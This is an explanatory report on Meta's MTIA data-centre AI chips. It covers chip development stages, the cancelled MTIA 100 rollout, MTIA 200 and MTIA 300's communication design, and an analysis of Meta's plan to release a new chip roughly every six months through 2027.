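# Meta's plan for a new MTIA chip every six months, and its deployment schedule through 2027

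## How an AI chip reaches a data centre, and what Meta had built by 2025

The Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) is a family of data-centre chips that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, designs to run its own artificial intelligence models. Meta announced four generations, MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, in *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) on 11 March 2026, and said it would release a new chip roughly every six months. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Meta develops the chips with the American semiconductor company Broadcom and that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. MTIA 300 was already in use at the time of the announcement, and the others were due to follow in 2026 and 2027.

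Meta plans a new MTIA chip every six months, but each chip takes much longer than that to develop. Designers have to forecast the work a chip will do, and Meta says the hardware often reaches production two years after the forecast. *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development* (2026), by the independent analysts at XPU.pub, puts the typical time from the start of design to deployment at two years or more. That time is spent on a sequence of steps that every chip designer has to follow. By 2025 Meta had taken two inference chips through most of these steps, and the first attempt had gone badly.

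### From design to mass deployment

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Some accelerators do training, which sets a model's parameters from data, and some do inference, which runs the finished model to answer a request. GPUs, originally graphics processors, are the usual choice for both, and Nvidia sells most of them. Meta started MTIA for the narrower job of inference for ranking and recommendation models, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that a user sees. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues), a paper Meta's engineers presented at the ISCA computer-architecture conference in June 2025, describes this work as a funnel. A first model cuts millions of candidates to tens of thousands, a second leaves a few hundred, and a third ranks those while the user waits. For one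 important advertising model, 99% of requests had to finish within a tenth of a second.

Design starts with a guess about what AI models will look like when the chip arrives. Architects then decide how much capacity the chip needs for arithmetic, memory and communication. Engineers write out the logic, simulate it to find mistakes and lay out the circuits. Finding mistakes, which engineers call verification, took about half of project time in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people on chip projects. Most projects in the survey were running late.

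The designers must also choose a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as TSMC's 7, 5 or 3 nanometre processes. The numbers are labels that no longer measure any particular part of a transistor. A newer node fits more circuitry into the same area. Meta's first chip, made at 7 nanometres, has 1.12 billion logic gates. The second, made at 5 nanometres, fits 2.35 billion in an area only 13 per cent larger.

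Both of those chips were single pieces of silicon, or dies. A designer can instead combine several smaller dies, called chiplets, in one package and make each on the node that suits it. MTIA 300, for example, has a 3 nanometre die for computing and a 5 nanometre die for input and output, according to ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The package can also hold high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data far faster than ordinary memory. Meta's first two chips had no HBM, which later limited what the second could run.

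Few companies do all of this alone. A design partner such as Broadcom supplies circuit blocks already proven in other chips and helps turn the customer's architecture into a layout that a factory can build. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs in its own factories.

Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the factory. The factory turns the design into a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit, and builds the chips layer by layer on silicon wafers. A typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes three to six months, according to *Meta Begins Testing its First in-house AI Training Chip*, a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat from March 2025. The factory then returns the first working samples, called first silicon.

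A mistake found after tape-out is expensive to fix. Before tape-out, engineers can correct it by editing a file and rerunning the simulations. Afterwards, it is in the masks and in every chip made from them. The engineers have to trace it in a physical chip whose internal signals they mostly cannot see, correct the design, verify it again, and pay for another manufacturing run. One repeat can take as long as the six-month interval between releases in Meta's 2026 plan.

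Repeat rounds are also normal. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5 per cent of respondents on projects of this kind reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024, and that the overwhelming majority needed several rounds before production. Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits if the problem looks bad, and some second rounds presumably fix small things. Even after a large allowance for both, first-time success would still be unusual. Companies like Meta may do worse than average. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, on the 2024 results, found the decline especially marked among firms that used to buy their chips and now design them, including the operators of the largest data-centre fleets.

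Engineers test the samples when they come back, both to find faults and to learn what the chip can do. Meta designed its second chip, MTIA 200, to run at 1.1 gigahertz. Coburn and colleagues describe a study of about 3,000 of the chips, with ten tests on each at three clock speeds. The pass rate hardly fell at 1.35 gigahertz, and Meta adopted that speed, gaining between 5 and 20 per cent in throughput on the models it tried.

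Volume production, or manufacture in large numbers, begins once the company trusts the design enough to order it. Mass deployment is the installation of those chips in data centres to do real work. Meta (2024) reports that MTIA 200 went from first silicon to live models in 16 regions in less than nine months. With three to six months in the factory before that, a chip on the same timetable needs 12 to 15 months after its design is finished. That leaves nine months to a year of a two-year total for the design. This estimate is rough because it combines one chip's record with typical industry figures, and it allows no time for a second tape-out.

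Meta attributed the speed of that last stage to software. Code for the first chip ran on the second, so engineers had live traffic on the second chip within days. Individual models could take much longer. One of Meta's five most important recommendation models took eight months to go from its first test on MTIA 200 to launch. In the first test, it delivered half as much performance for its cost as the same model on GPUs, and by launch it delivered 1.8 times as much. Other engineers kept changing the model during those months, and the computation per item scored grew from 140 million operations to 940 million.

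Some faults appear only in a large fleet. MTIA 200 uses LPDDR, a cheap, low-power type of memory with no built-in error correction. The designers had put a correction circuit in the chip's memory controller but left open whether to switch it on, because nobody had good data on how often such memory fails at scale. In a sample of 1,700 servers, 24 per cent showed errors. Meta's engineers injected faults to see which parts of a model could tolerate them, tried less demanding forms of protection, and asked the product teams whether they could accept the errors. They eventually switched the correction on, which reduced throughput by 10 to 15 per cent.

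The second fault was a design flaw. Under heavy load, when the chip's control processor requested data from the host computer's memory, the reply had to queue behind earlier traffic. That traffic was waiting for the control processor, which was itself waiting for the reply. About 1 per cent of servers in a stress test lost contact with a chip this way, as did about 0.1 per cent of production servers running certain models. Meta fixed the flaw by updating the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, to move the data into the chip's own memory. A firmware release normally takes 18 days to reach the whole fleet but can take three hours in an emergency.

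Both repairs avoided a new tape-out, partly by luck, because the correction circuit was already in the silicon and software could work around the deadlock. A comparable flaw that couldn't be fixed in either way would have delayed the chip by months.

### MTIA 100 and the rollout Meta cancelled

Meta (2023) presented the first chip on 18 May 2023, about three years after its engineers designed it. Meta originally called it MTIA v1 and later renamed it MTIA 100. The company had found GPUs inefficient for some of its recommendation models and wanted a small, low-power chip to run them. The chip has a grid of 64 processing elements, each with two small processor cores and fixed circuits for common operations. It draws about 25 watts, and twelve fit in a server.

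Meta compared the chip's work per watt with that of a GPU and an Intel accelerator on five recommendation models. The chip did better on the models of low and medium complexity and worse on the most complex one, for which Meta had not yet optimised its software. Paul and Nellis reported for Reuters that Meta was presenting the chip as a learning opportunity.

By then Meta had apparently given up on deploying it widely. A few weeks earlier, a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2023) had described what happened, based on an internal memo and interviews with 12 people. Until 2022 Meta ran most of its AI work on CPUs, and it had begun to use its own inference chip alongside them. By 2021 this combination was proving slower and less efficient than a system built around GPUs, which could also run a wider range of models than Meta's chip. Meta had planned a large-scale rollout of the chip for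 2022, but it cancelled the rollout and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs that year. Reuters' later account, in Asharq Al-Awsat, adds that the chip had failed in a small-scale test deployment, so Meta had already paid for the design and at least one tape-out.

The complaint in these reports was that the chip, with the system around it, was too slow and too inflexible for what Meta needed by the time it was ready. None of the reports mentions a defect in the silicon, and a second tape-out of the same design would not have fixed the problems they describe.

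Besides buying GPUs, Meta had to overhaul its data centres to house them. GPUs draw more power than CPUs, give off more heat and have to sit close together, so the data centres needed 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity and new liquid cooling. The overhaul raised capital spending by about $4 billion a quarter and led Meta to pause or cancel building work at four sites.

The abandoned chip was very probably MTIA 100, though Meta declined to comment on whether it had dropped a chip at all. The dates and purpose match, and Joshi's *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, an analysis for the research firm TechInsights, treats the two as one chip, MTIA, which was begun in 2020, due for full rollout in 2022, and then not widely used. Coburn and colleagues call MTIA 100 "experimental", which is consistent with this.

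### MTIA 200, the chip that reached the fleet

Meta announced the successor on 10 April 2024, when it was already serving live models. Coburn and colleagues call it MTIA 2i in their ISCA paper, and Meta now calls it MTIA 200. Its layout closely follows the first chip's, with more of nearly everything. The specifications below come from the ISCA paper.

| | MTIA 100 | MTIA 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2023 | April 2024 |
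| TSMC process node | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Clock speed | 0.8 GHz | 1.35 GHz |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 102 trillion | 354 trillion |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 256 MB |
| Off-chip memory (LPDDR5) | 32–64 GB | 64–128 GB |
| Off-chip memory bandwidth | 176 GB/s | 204.8 GB/s |
| Maximum design power | 35 W | 85 W |

Meta's 2024 announcement listed the old chip's power as 25 watts and the new chip's as 90. Based on those figures, XPU.pub remarked in *Meta MTIA Metes Out Recommendations* that tripling the speed would be more impressive if power had not risen 3.6 times. The figures in the table put the increase at about 2.4 times. Meta reported that performance per watt improved 1.5 times for the whole system, in which each host computer supports more accelerators than before.

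Meta moved more slowly than the gap of just under eleven months between the two announcements suggests. The first chip's design dates from 2020, and the second was in production by April 2024. No one can measure the time between mass deployments, because MTIA 100 was never mass-deployed. On the public record, Meta had no established cadence before MTIA 300.

Meta did have a chip that saved money. MTIA 200 cut the total cost of ownership (purchase plus running costs) by an average of 44 per cent compared with GPUs for the models that Meta moved to it. A server with 24 of the chips did about as much work as one with eight GPUs. The comparison is Meta's own, against a GPU that the paper does not name, and it covers the models that Meta chose to launch on the chip, which are likely to be the ones that suited it. The saving was more in money than in electricity. Of nine production models in the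 paper, all delivered more performance for the cost on MTIA 200 than on the GPU, but four delivered less performance per watt.

The chip's limits came from its memory. Recommendation models reuse a lot of data, so Meta could keep most of what they needed in the large on-chip memory and rely on cheap LPDDR for the rest. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, don't work that way. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chip has to read essentially all of the model's parameters. Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, has about 7 billion parameters, which at two bytes each come to 14 gigabytes. At 204.8 gigabytes a second, one pass takes

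$$\frac{14\ \text{GB}}{204.8\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.068\ \text{s},$$

or 68 milliseconds, before any other delay. Meta's limit was 60. This back-of-envelope figure, for a single chip, agrees with what Coburn and colleagues measured: MTIA 200 processed the user's prompt in time but then produced the answer too slowly. More arithmetic would not have helped. Faster memory would have, and HBM is the usual way to get it.

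According to the paper, the omission arose because Meta designed MTIA 200 before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, set off the demand for language models. At least 16 months passed between the main design choices and the chip's announcement, and by then language models, which the chip could not serve, had become the most talked-about use of AI. The chip held up better at its intended job. It could run new kinds of recommendation model that appeared after Meta had frozen the design, though the engineers had to find some inventive uses for its circuits.

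It is unclear how many of these chips Meta installed. In March 2026 Meta said that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, but it did not break the number down by generation. Most were presumably MTIA 200s, since MTIA 100 saw little use and MTIA 300 was new. XPU.pub wrote that same month that MTIA 200 had seen only limited deployment. The 1,700 servers in the memory-error sample, at 24 chips each, would alone hold about 41,000 chips, which is more than a token deployment. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the chips are small. If three chips do the work of one GPU, 300,000 would do the work of about 100,000 GPUs, and only on the models that suit them.

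### The first training chip, 2025

Both of these chips did inference only. When Meta cancelled the 2022 rollout, it also planned a more ambitious chip that could train models as well, and Reuters' sources expected that project to finish around 2025. Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business* quotes a public timetable that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, gave in January 2025. Meta planned to expand its use of MTIA for ranking and recommendation inference through 2025, then use it to train the same kinds of model in 2026.

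On 12 March 2025, Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Meta had completed the first tape-out of a training chip with TSMC and begun a small test deployment. If the test went well, Meta would increase production for wide use. The earlier inference chip had failed at the same stage. Meta and TSMC declined to comment, but Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, had told an investor conference the week before that the company was working out how to train recommendation systems on its own chips, with generative AI to come later. He called the chip effort so far "kind of a walk, crawl, run situation".

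The chip on test was probably MTIA 300. Meta (2026) describes MTIA 300 as the first chip in the family that it optimised for training recommendation models, and by March 2026 it was in production for that work, in line with Li's timetable. However, TrendForce's *Meta Reportedly Tests in-house AI Chip on TSMC’s 5nm* (2025) relayed a Taiwanese press report that put the test chip on TSMC's 5 nanometre node, while MTIA 300's computing die is on 3 nanometres. The press report may have given the node of the input-output die, which is 5 nanometres, or it may have been wrong. It also called the chip "MTIA v2", a name that better suits the inference chip Meta already had in service. If the test chip was MTIA 300, it took about a year to get from a small test deployment to confirmed production use.

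## MTIA 300, the chip already in use when the plan was announced

In March 2026 Meta described MTIA 300 as "in production for R&R training", meaning that the chip was already training ranking and recommendation (R&R) models for Meta's apps. Meta uses "production" here to mean live service, though chipmakers often use it to mean manufacturing.

That work probably began within a year of the test deployment in March 2025, but Meta's announcement gives neither a date nor a number of chips. InfoQ's *Meta Expands Its Custom Silicon Strategy From Compute Into Networking* (2026) describes Meta's "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips as inference chips, so that total doesn't show how many MTIA 300s there are. The best evidence of scale is the size of individual training jobs. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers on the chip's communication software, records the traffic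 in two real jobs, one on 40 chips and one on 256. Meta therefore had at least a few hundred of the chips by August 2026, and presumably many more, since two jobs of that size would hardly justify designing a chip.

Work on MTIA 300 must have begun several years before the announcement. If design and manufacture took 12 to 18 months before the March 2025 test, work started around the end of 2023 or earlier. Nvidia's main data-centre GPU at the time was the H100, and its successor, the H200, was about to arrive with more and faster memory. MTIA 300 very probably had to compete with these two GPUs, and Meta later compared it with the H100. Meta's announcement is vaguer about the later chips' rivals, calling MTIA 400 competitive with unnamed "leading commercial products".

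The table shows how much the balance between arithmetic and memory in MTIA 300 differs from that in Nvidia's GPUs. The arithmetic figure for MTIA 300 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026), and the memory figures come from Wccftech's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*. The GPU figures are Nvidia's specifications for the versions used in large servers.

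| | MTIA 300 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 1.2 quadrillion | about 2 quadrillion | about 2 quadrillion |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.12 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Bandwidth to nearby chips, each way | up to 1 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |

MTIA 300 has about 60 per cent of the H100's peak arithmetic throughput, but nearly twice its memory bandwidth and more than twice its bandwidth to neighbouring chips. This balance would usually be poorly suited to training a large language model, but recommendation models have different requirements.

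### Why recommendation models need so much communication

A recommendation model handles things that have no natural numerical form, such as particular users, posts and advertisers. It represents each one as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and stores the lists as rows in embedding tables. Training adjusts the numbers until they capture something useful, such as which users tend to like the same posts. According to *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026), a post on Meta's engineering blog, these tables can hold over 99% of a model's parameters.

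The tables are also very large. A table with 128 numbers for each of a billion posts would have 128 billion parameters. At four bytes each, the parameters would take up 512 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of an MTIA 300.

The simplest way to train a model on many chips is to put a complete copy on each chip and give the copies different examples to learn from. Mudigere, Hao and colleagues (2021) point out that this doesn't work for recommendation models, which can have trillions of parameters, because every chip would need room for all of them. Engineers also can't split the model the way they split other neural networks, because each training example needs different rows of the tables.

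Engineers usually combine the two methods. They divide the embedding tables among the chips and copy the remaining layers, which turn embeddings into a prediction, onto every chip. The chips then have to exchange data in two main ways at every training step.

Suppose there are only two chips, with the table of users on chip A and the table of advertisements on chip B. Chip A is processing an example in which Anna sees an advertisement for shoes, while chip B is processing one in which Ben sees an advertisement for a phone. Chip A needs the row for the shoes from chip B, and chip B needs Ben's row from chip A. They exchange these rows through an AllToAll, in which every chip sends a different piece of data to every other chip. Real jobs do this for many examples at once. Because the pieces differ in size, the software uses a variant called AllToAllv, which takes more time than any other kind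 of communication in these models.

Each chip then runs its example through its own copy of the shared layers and calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. For one parameter, chip A might get +4 and chip B −2. If each chip applied its own result, the two copies would no longer match. An AllReduce adds up the results from all the chips and gives every chip the total. Both chips now have +2, so they make the same change and their copies stay identical.

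With more chips, the software can arrange an AllReduce as a ring, which Bland and colleagues illustrate with four chips. Each chip splits its results into four parts. It passes one part at a time to the next chip, which adds its own figures before passing the sum on. After three steps, each chip has the finished total for one part, and three more steps carry the finished parts around to the others. If there are $N$ chips and each starts with $S$ bytes of results, each one has to send

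$$2 \times \frac{N-1}{N} \times S$$

bytes. That is 1.5 times $S$ for four chips, and close to twice $S$ for a large job. A third exchange, AllGather, simply collects a piece of data from every chip and gives the full set to all of them.

A chip can't always do other work while it waits for any of these exchanges. When it can't, more arithmetic capacity would not help.

### Message engines and the software that runs them

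MTIA 300 combines one computing chiplet, two network chiplets and several stacks of HBM in a single package. The computing chiplet has 72 processing elements in a 12 by 6 grid. Each contains two small processor cores and separate circuits for multiplying matrices, applying mathematical functions, adding up results and moving data. Meta also put some spare processing elements on the die so it can still use a chip with a small manufacturing defect.

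The more unusual hardware around this grid includes 16 message engines, in two groups of eight, that handle communication separately from the model's calculations. On a GPU, communication software such as Nvidia's NCCL runs on the same processors as those calculations. NCCL uses only a few of these processors, but they can't be used for training while it runs on them.

A message engine has three parts. A small processor core reads a list of instructions from memory and identifies the ones that are ready to run. An interface passes requests for data transfers to the right network adapter. The third part, near-memory compute, is a circuit beside the memory that does the additions for an AllReduce, so the data doesn't have to travel to the processing grid and back. It can do little besides add and copy. It adds in 32-bit precision even when its inputs have only 16 bits, which limits rounding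 errors. Together the 16 circuits can handle 2.8 terabytes a second, more than double the chip's total network bandwidth, so the additions should not slow the transfers.

Meta designed the Hoot Collective Communication Library (HCCL) together with this hardware. HCCL runs partly on the host, the ordinary computer that controls the chip. Before an exchange starts, the host lists every send, receive and addition, and which operations have to wait for which others. It copies this plan to the chip, and the message engines then carry it out without the host.

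The host can prepare the plan while the chip is busy with earlier work. Bland and colleagues found that preparation done this way added no time to the training jobs they checked. HCCL can also reuse a saved plan, which takes less than 10 microseconds. Engineers who train models don't have to write any of this, because HCCL works through PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks.

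Meta's post lists a few other ways the system reduces communication or uses the fast network. The large memory lets each chip process more examples at a time, so a job needs fewer chips. The system has one host CPU per accelerator, an unusually high ratio, and the CPUs can take over some of the heavier calculations for updating the parameters. The network is also fast enough for the chips to send numbers in more precise formats, which use more bandwidth.

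### How the network bandwidth is divided

Each network chiplet has six adapters, and each adapter carries 800 gigabits a second. With eight bits to a byte, the total is

$$\frac{12 \times 800\ \text{Gb/s}}{8} = 1{,}200\ \text{GB/s},$$

or 1.2 terabytes a second. In a typical GPU server the network adapters are separate devices, and data reaches them over PCIe, the standard connection between components in a computer. MTIA 300's adapters are in the same package as the processor and can read and write its memory directly.

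Meta also made transfers start faster. Normally a processor puts a request in memory and then signals the adapter, which has to fetch the request. On MTIA 300 the processor writes the request straight into the adapter, which saves about 800 nanoseconds each time, according to Krishnamurthy and Bland. But the adapter needs enough memory of its own to hold the requests, which limits how many connections it can keep open. Bland and colleagues say they have not run into this limit in practice.

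The same adapters serve two networks. One connects the 16 chips in a rack, which form a scale-up domain, a group of chips linked closely enough to work almost as one machine. The other connects the racks to each other. Meta can attach each adapter to either network, so it can change the balance later without changing the chip. Its engineers have described two different ways of dividing them:

| Source | Within a rack | Between racks | Spare |
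|---|---|---|---|
| Bland and colleagues, initial set-up | 8 adapters, 800 GB/s | 2 adapters, 200 GB/s | 2 adapters |
| Krishnamurthy and Bland | up to 1 TB/s, equal to 10 adapters | 200 GB/s, equal to 2 adapters | none |

The second version may be a later set-up or the most that the hardware allows. In tests, HCCL reached 940 gigabytes a second within a rack, which is more than eight adapters can carry. Either the tests used ten adapters for traffic within the rack, or the two that normally connect the racks also carried some of it. Bland and colleagues describe a set-up with 1 terabyte a second in total, which would allow the latter.

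Both versions leave only 200 gigabytes a second between racks, and this matters for any job on more than 16 chips. In an AllToAll on 32 chips, about half of each chip's data has to leave the rack. If a fraction $f$ of the data leaves, the slower network limits the overall rate to roughly

$$\frac{200\ \text{GB/s}}{f}.$$

This comes to 400 gigabytes a second for 32 chips, about 330 for 40 and a little over 210 for 256. These are rough upper limits rather than measurements, but Bland and colleagues saw the rate fall towards the speed of the slower network as jobs grew.

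AllGather is affected much less, reaching 838 gigabytes a second on 128 chips, or eight full racks. Every chip in a rack needs the same data, so HCCL can minimize traffic between racks and share the data over the fast network inside each one. It can't do this for AllToAll, because each piece of data is meant for only one chip. These models also spend more time on AllToAll than on any other exchange, so the narrow connection between racks is probably the main weakness of the design for very large jobs. Meta can move adapters to the network between racks, but this would reduce bandwidth within each rack.

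### The results, and what Meta compared them with

Meta made all the performance measurements that follow on a chip it builds for its own data centres. The measurements use several different baselines.

Bland and colleagues tested how much communication slows calculation on MTIA 300. They had 16 chips multiply matrices large enough to keep the whole processing grid busy while the message engines ran 100 exchanges one after another. The chips lost at most about 0.5 per cent of their computing speed compared with doing the multiplication alone. The engineers think this loss came from the network adapters and the processing grid sharing HBM. The result is good evidence that the message engines work as Meta designed them to, at least within one rack. The test did not cover larger jobs, and it was a synthetic benchmark, so it does not show how much faster a real model trains.

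Meta's engineering post contrasts this loss with one of over 20 per cent on "traditional GPUs". InfoQ presents the GPU figure as a measurement on a particular architecture, but the post says only that GPUs "can see" losses of this size, and does not name a model or describe a test. GPUs plausibly lose much more than MTIA 300, because they run both kinds of work on the same processors, but the exact gap is less certain.

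The 940 gigabytes a second also comes from a synthetic benchmark, although the post lists it under "Performance in Production". HCCL reached 94 per cent of the hardware's theoretical maximum of 1 terabyte a second. Bland and colleagues left the delay in scheduling each exchange out of their timings, on the grounds that a real model would usually overlap it with other work. That seems reasonable for large transfers, but a one-megabyte message takes only about a microsecond to send at this speed, so a delay of a few microseconds would matter a lot for small messages.

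Bland and colleagues compare MTIA 300 directly with the H100, drawing on *MTIA-3*, the main technical paper on the chip, which Meta's MTIA team presented at the ISCA conference in 2026. MTIA 300 was notably faster when 16 or more chips exchanged data or when messages were larger than 16 megabytes. The H100 running NCCL tended to be faster with small messages. Bland and colleagues attribute MTIA 300's lead to its larger scale-up domain and to having 2.2 times the H100's bandwidth within that domain. The ratio matches 1 terabyte a second against the H100's 450 gigabytes, which is some evidence for the version of the network with ten adapters inside the rack.

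The weakness with small messages probably has little effect on Meta's training. Most of the exchanges in the two real jobs that Bland and colleagues recorded were medium-sized or large.

The engineering post reports one result from a real model. Meta ran a production recommendation model with 150 billion parameters on 40 chips, and total communication time was 3.9 times shorter than on "the equivalent GPU cluster". The post doesn't name the GPU or explain what made the cluster equivalent. It could have had the same number of chips, the same cost or the same power, which would be quite different comparisons.

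It is also easy to read too much into the 3.9, because it applies only to communication. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of the training time on the GPUs goes on communication that doesn't overlap with anything else, and that the two systems calculate equally fast. The speed-up for the whole job is then

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/3.9}.$$

Training as a whole becomes about 1.6 times as fast if communication takes up half of the time on the GPUs, and about 1.2 times as fast if it takes up a quarter. Meta's post does not give the fraction for this model.

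Meta gave a broader and more modest assessment in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. ServeTheHome, which covered the talk live, reported that MTIA 300 had achieved parity with GPUs at a competitive total cost of ownership. It also reported a speed-up of more than 1.8 times in both the forward pass, in which a model makes its predictions, and the backward pass, in which the chip calculates the changes to the parameters. It didn't give a baseline for the speed-up, and it's hard to see how the chip could both match GPUs and be 1.8 times as fast as them on the same measure.

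One possible explanation is that the larger figure covers only the parts of training that depend on memory. ServeTheHome attributes the speed-up partly to memory and cache bandwidth, and MTIA 300's HBM bandwidth is 1.8 times that of the H100. A chip with that much more memory bandwidth but less computing power could well perform about the same as the H100 over a whole training job. This is a guess, and the result would also depend on the model being trained.

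If MTIA 300 is roughly on par with GPUs, its main advantage would have to be cost. Meta's word "competitive" is a weaker claim than it could make for MTIA 200, which had an average saving of 44 per cent. Still, training is harder than inference, and a chip that roughly matched a GPU at training in real use would be a considerable step up for Meta.

### What the later chips take from it

In its announcement, Meta calls MTIA 300's communication hardware the foundation for the chips that follow, naming the network chiplets, message engines and near-memory compute. For MTIA 400, ServeTheHome lists two network chiplets and upgraded message engines with the same basic parts. However, traffic between racks on MTIA 400 goes through a PCIe switch instead of the built-in adapters. HCCL also carries over, and Bland and colleagues wrote some of its features with the later chips in mind.

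Those chips are designed mainly for generative AI inference, which does not suit hardware designed around recommendation training well. Inference tends to involve fewer chips and smaller messages, and a user is waiting for the answer, so low latency matters more than total bandwidth. The H100 also tended to beat MTIA 300 on small messages.

Bland and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the delay. Usually, an exchange passes through a control core and then a message engine before reaching the network. The first method lets the processing elements send requests directly to the network adapters, while a message engine only counts finished transfers. Sending a request this way takes about 450 nanoseconds longer than using a message engine, because the processing element has to prepare the request itself, but it avoids the much longer wait to schedule a separate exchange. With this method, an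 AllReduce or AllToAll among the chips in a rack took less than 6 microseconds.

The other change keeps the message engines but sends them their instructions early. HCCL loads the exchange while the processing grid is still calculating, and a message engine holds it until the grid signals that the data is ready. In one example, the exchange appeared to last 123 microseconds, but it spent all but 31 of them waiting for the calculation to finish.

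Software changes may not reduce the delay much further. Bland and colleagues found that the network round trip now accounts for most of the delay in their fastest exchanges, and they expect that further improvement would probably require changing the network itself.

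## March 2026: the six-month schedule and how it is meant to work

On 11 March 2026 Meta published a long technical post about the four chips, along with a shorter press announcement. It gave dates for only two of the chips, and both dates were for mass deployment.

### What Meta announced

| Chip | Status in March 2026 | Date given | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | In production, training recommendation models | Already in use | Live service |
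| MTIA 400 | Lab testing finished | None | – |
| MTIA 450 | None given | Early 2027 | Mass deployment |
| MTIA 500 | None given | 2027 | Mass deployment |

MTIA 400 had the least definite schedule. Meta said it was "on the path to deploying it in our data centers", which could mean the chip was a month or a year from use. Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* describes the chip as still in lab testing, but this contradicts Meta's wording. Meta also said that all four chips were in use or due in 2026 or 2027. Since MTIA 300 was in use and the last two were due in 2027, MTIA 400 must have been the one meant for 2026. This fits an interview with Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, in LexisNexis' *Meta unveils plans for batch of in-house AI chips* (2026), which reports that the remaining three chips would arrive "this year and in 2027".

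Meta's stated date for MTIA 500 is simply 2027. Six months after early 2027 would be some time between July and September, but Meta could install the chip in December and still meet that date. Tom's Hardware says "later in 2027", which is a safe inference from the order of the chips but hardly more precise.

These dates fit quite different release intervals. There are three intervals between the four chips. If MTIA 300 went into production in March 2026, the latest possible month, and MTIA 500 reaches mass deployment in June 2027, the average interval is 15 ÷ 3 = 5 months. If MTIA 300 went into production in September 2025 and MTIA 500 reaches mass deployment in December 2027, the average is 27 ÷ 3 = 9 months. Meta could therefore meet every date it gave and still exceed the six-month interval by an average of three months.

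Meta also doesn't promise a six-month interval. In the technical post, it says it has "built the capability to ship a new chip roughly every six months", and in the press announcement, Meta (2026) says "every six months or less". It doesn't define "ship" or "release" in either place, or say how many chips count as a mass deployment. The press announcement allows two years for all four chips, which would run to March 2028, while Bloomberg Law's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) gives the end of 2027. The earlier deadline is the better one to hold Meta to, because it matches the dates for the individual chips.

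### Why Meta wants a chip every six months

Meta's main reason for the six-month schedule, according to the technical post, is that AI models change faster than chips do. Designers who have to guess two years ahead will sometimes guess wrong. Meta's designers planned MTIA 200 before ChatGPT, and the chip turned out to be too slow for language models. Meta says it would rather improve its chips in small steps than keep "placing a bet and waiting for a long period of time".

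A shorter interval helps with this less than one might expect. Suppose that a new kind of model appears and none of Meta's chips suits it. Meta has to wait for the next design to start, and then for that chip to go through its whole development. If development takes $D$ months and a new design starts every $T$ months, the average wait is

$$D + \frac{T}{2}.$$

With a development time of 24 months, a company that starts a new chip every two years waits 36 months on average and 48 at most. A company that starts one every six months waits 27 months on average and 30 at most. The interval is three-quarters shorter, but the average wait falls by only a quarter because most of the wait is development time. These figures assume that a design can't change once work on it has started. If Meta's engineers can make changes partway through, the wait would be shorter.

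Frequent releases also let Meta adopt new manufacturing processes, memory and packaging sooner. Suppliers improve these on their own timetables, and with a new chip every six months, Meta doesn't have to wait long to use an improvement.

Meta also says in its press announcement that the fast pace minimises the cost of developing and deploying new chips. This is hard to accept as stated, since four chips cost more to develop than one. In the technical post, Meta more plausibly attributes the savings to reusing parts of earlier designs and says the benefits of better chips can offset the cost of developing them.

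Song gave a different reason in his interview. According to LexisNexis, he tied the six-month interval to the number of data centres Meta is building, saying "That is the reality of how quickly our infrastructure is being built out." In January Meta had said it expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. If a company installs chips at a steady rate and always uses its newest design, that design will on average have been out for half the release interval, which is three months with a six-month interval and nine months with an 18-month one. The difference matters more when a company is building quickly, because it installs more chips of whichever design is current.

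Meta's planned six-month interval is about half that of its main competitors. Meta puts the industry's usual interval at one to two years. The IEEE Communications Society gives 12 to 18 months for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It gets the dates of Meta's first two chips wrong, so its other figures may also be unreliable, but Meta's engineers use the same range for the hardware in their own data centres. The lower end looks more accurate for Nvidia and AMD, which both said in 2024 that they would release a new data-centre accelerator every year. Google announced the sixth generation of its TPU accelerators in May 2024 and the seventh 11 months later, in April 2025.

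The comparison depends on what counts as a new chip. Nvidia's H200 was essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, but Nvidia gave it its own name and place in the product sequence. A company can release chips much more often if some of them are upgrades like this.

### Four projects at once

A six-month release interval does not require anyone to develop a chip in six months. If each chip takes 24 months, in line with Meta's figure of two years, and one comes out every six, the number of projects under way at any time is

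$$\frac{24}{6} = 4.$$

The table shows how this works for four imaginary chips. It assumes ten months for design, five for manufacturing the first samples, and nine for testing, volume production and installation. These durations roughly match the typical figures and Meta's experience with MTIA 200.

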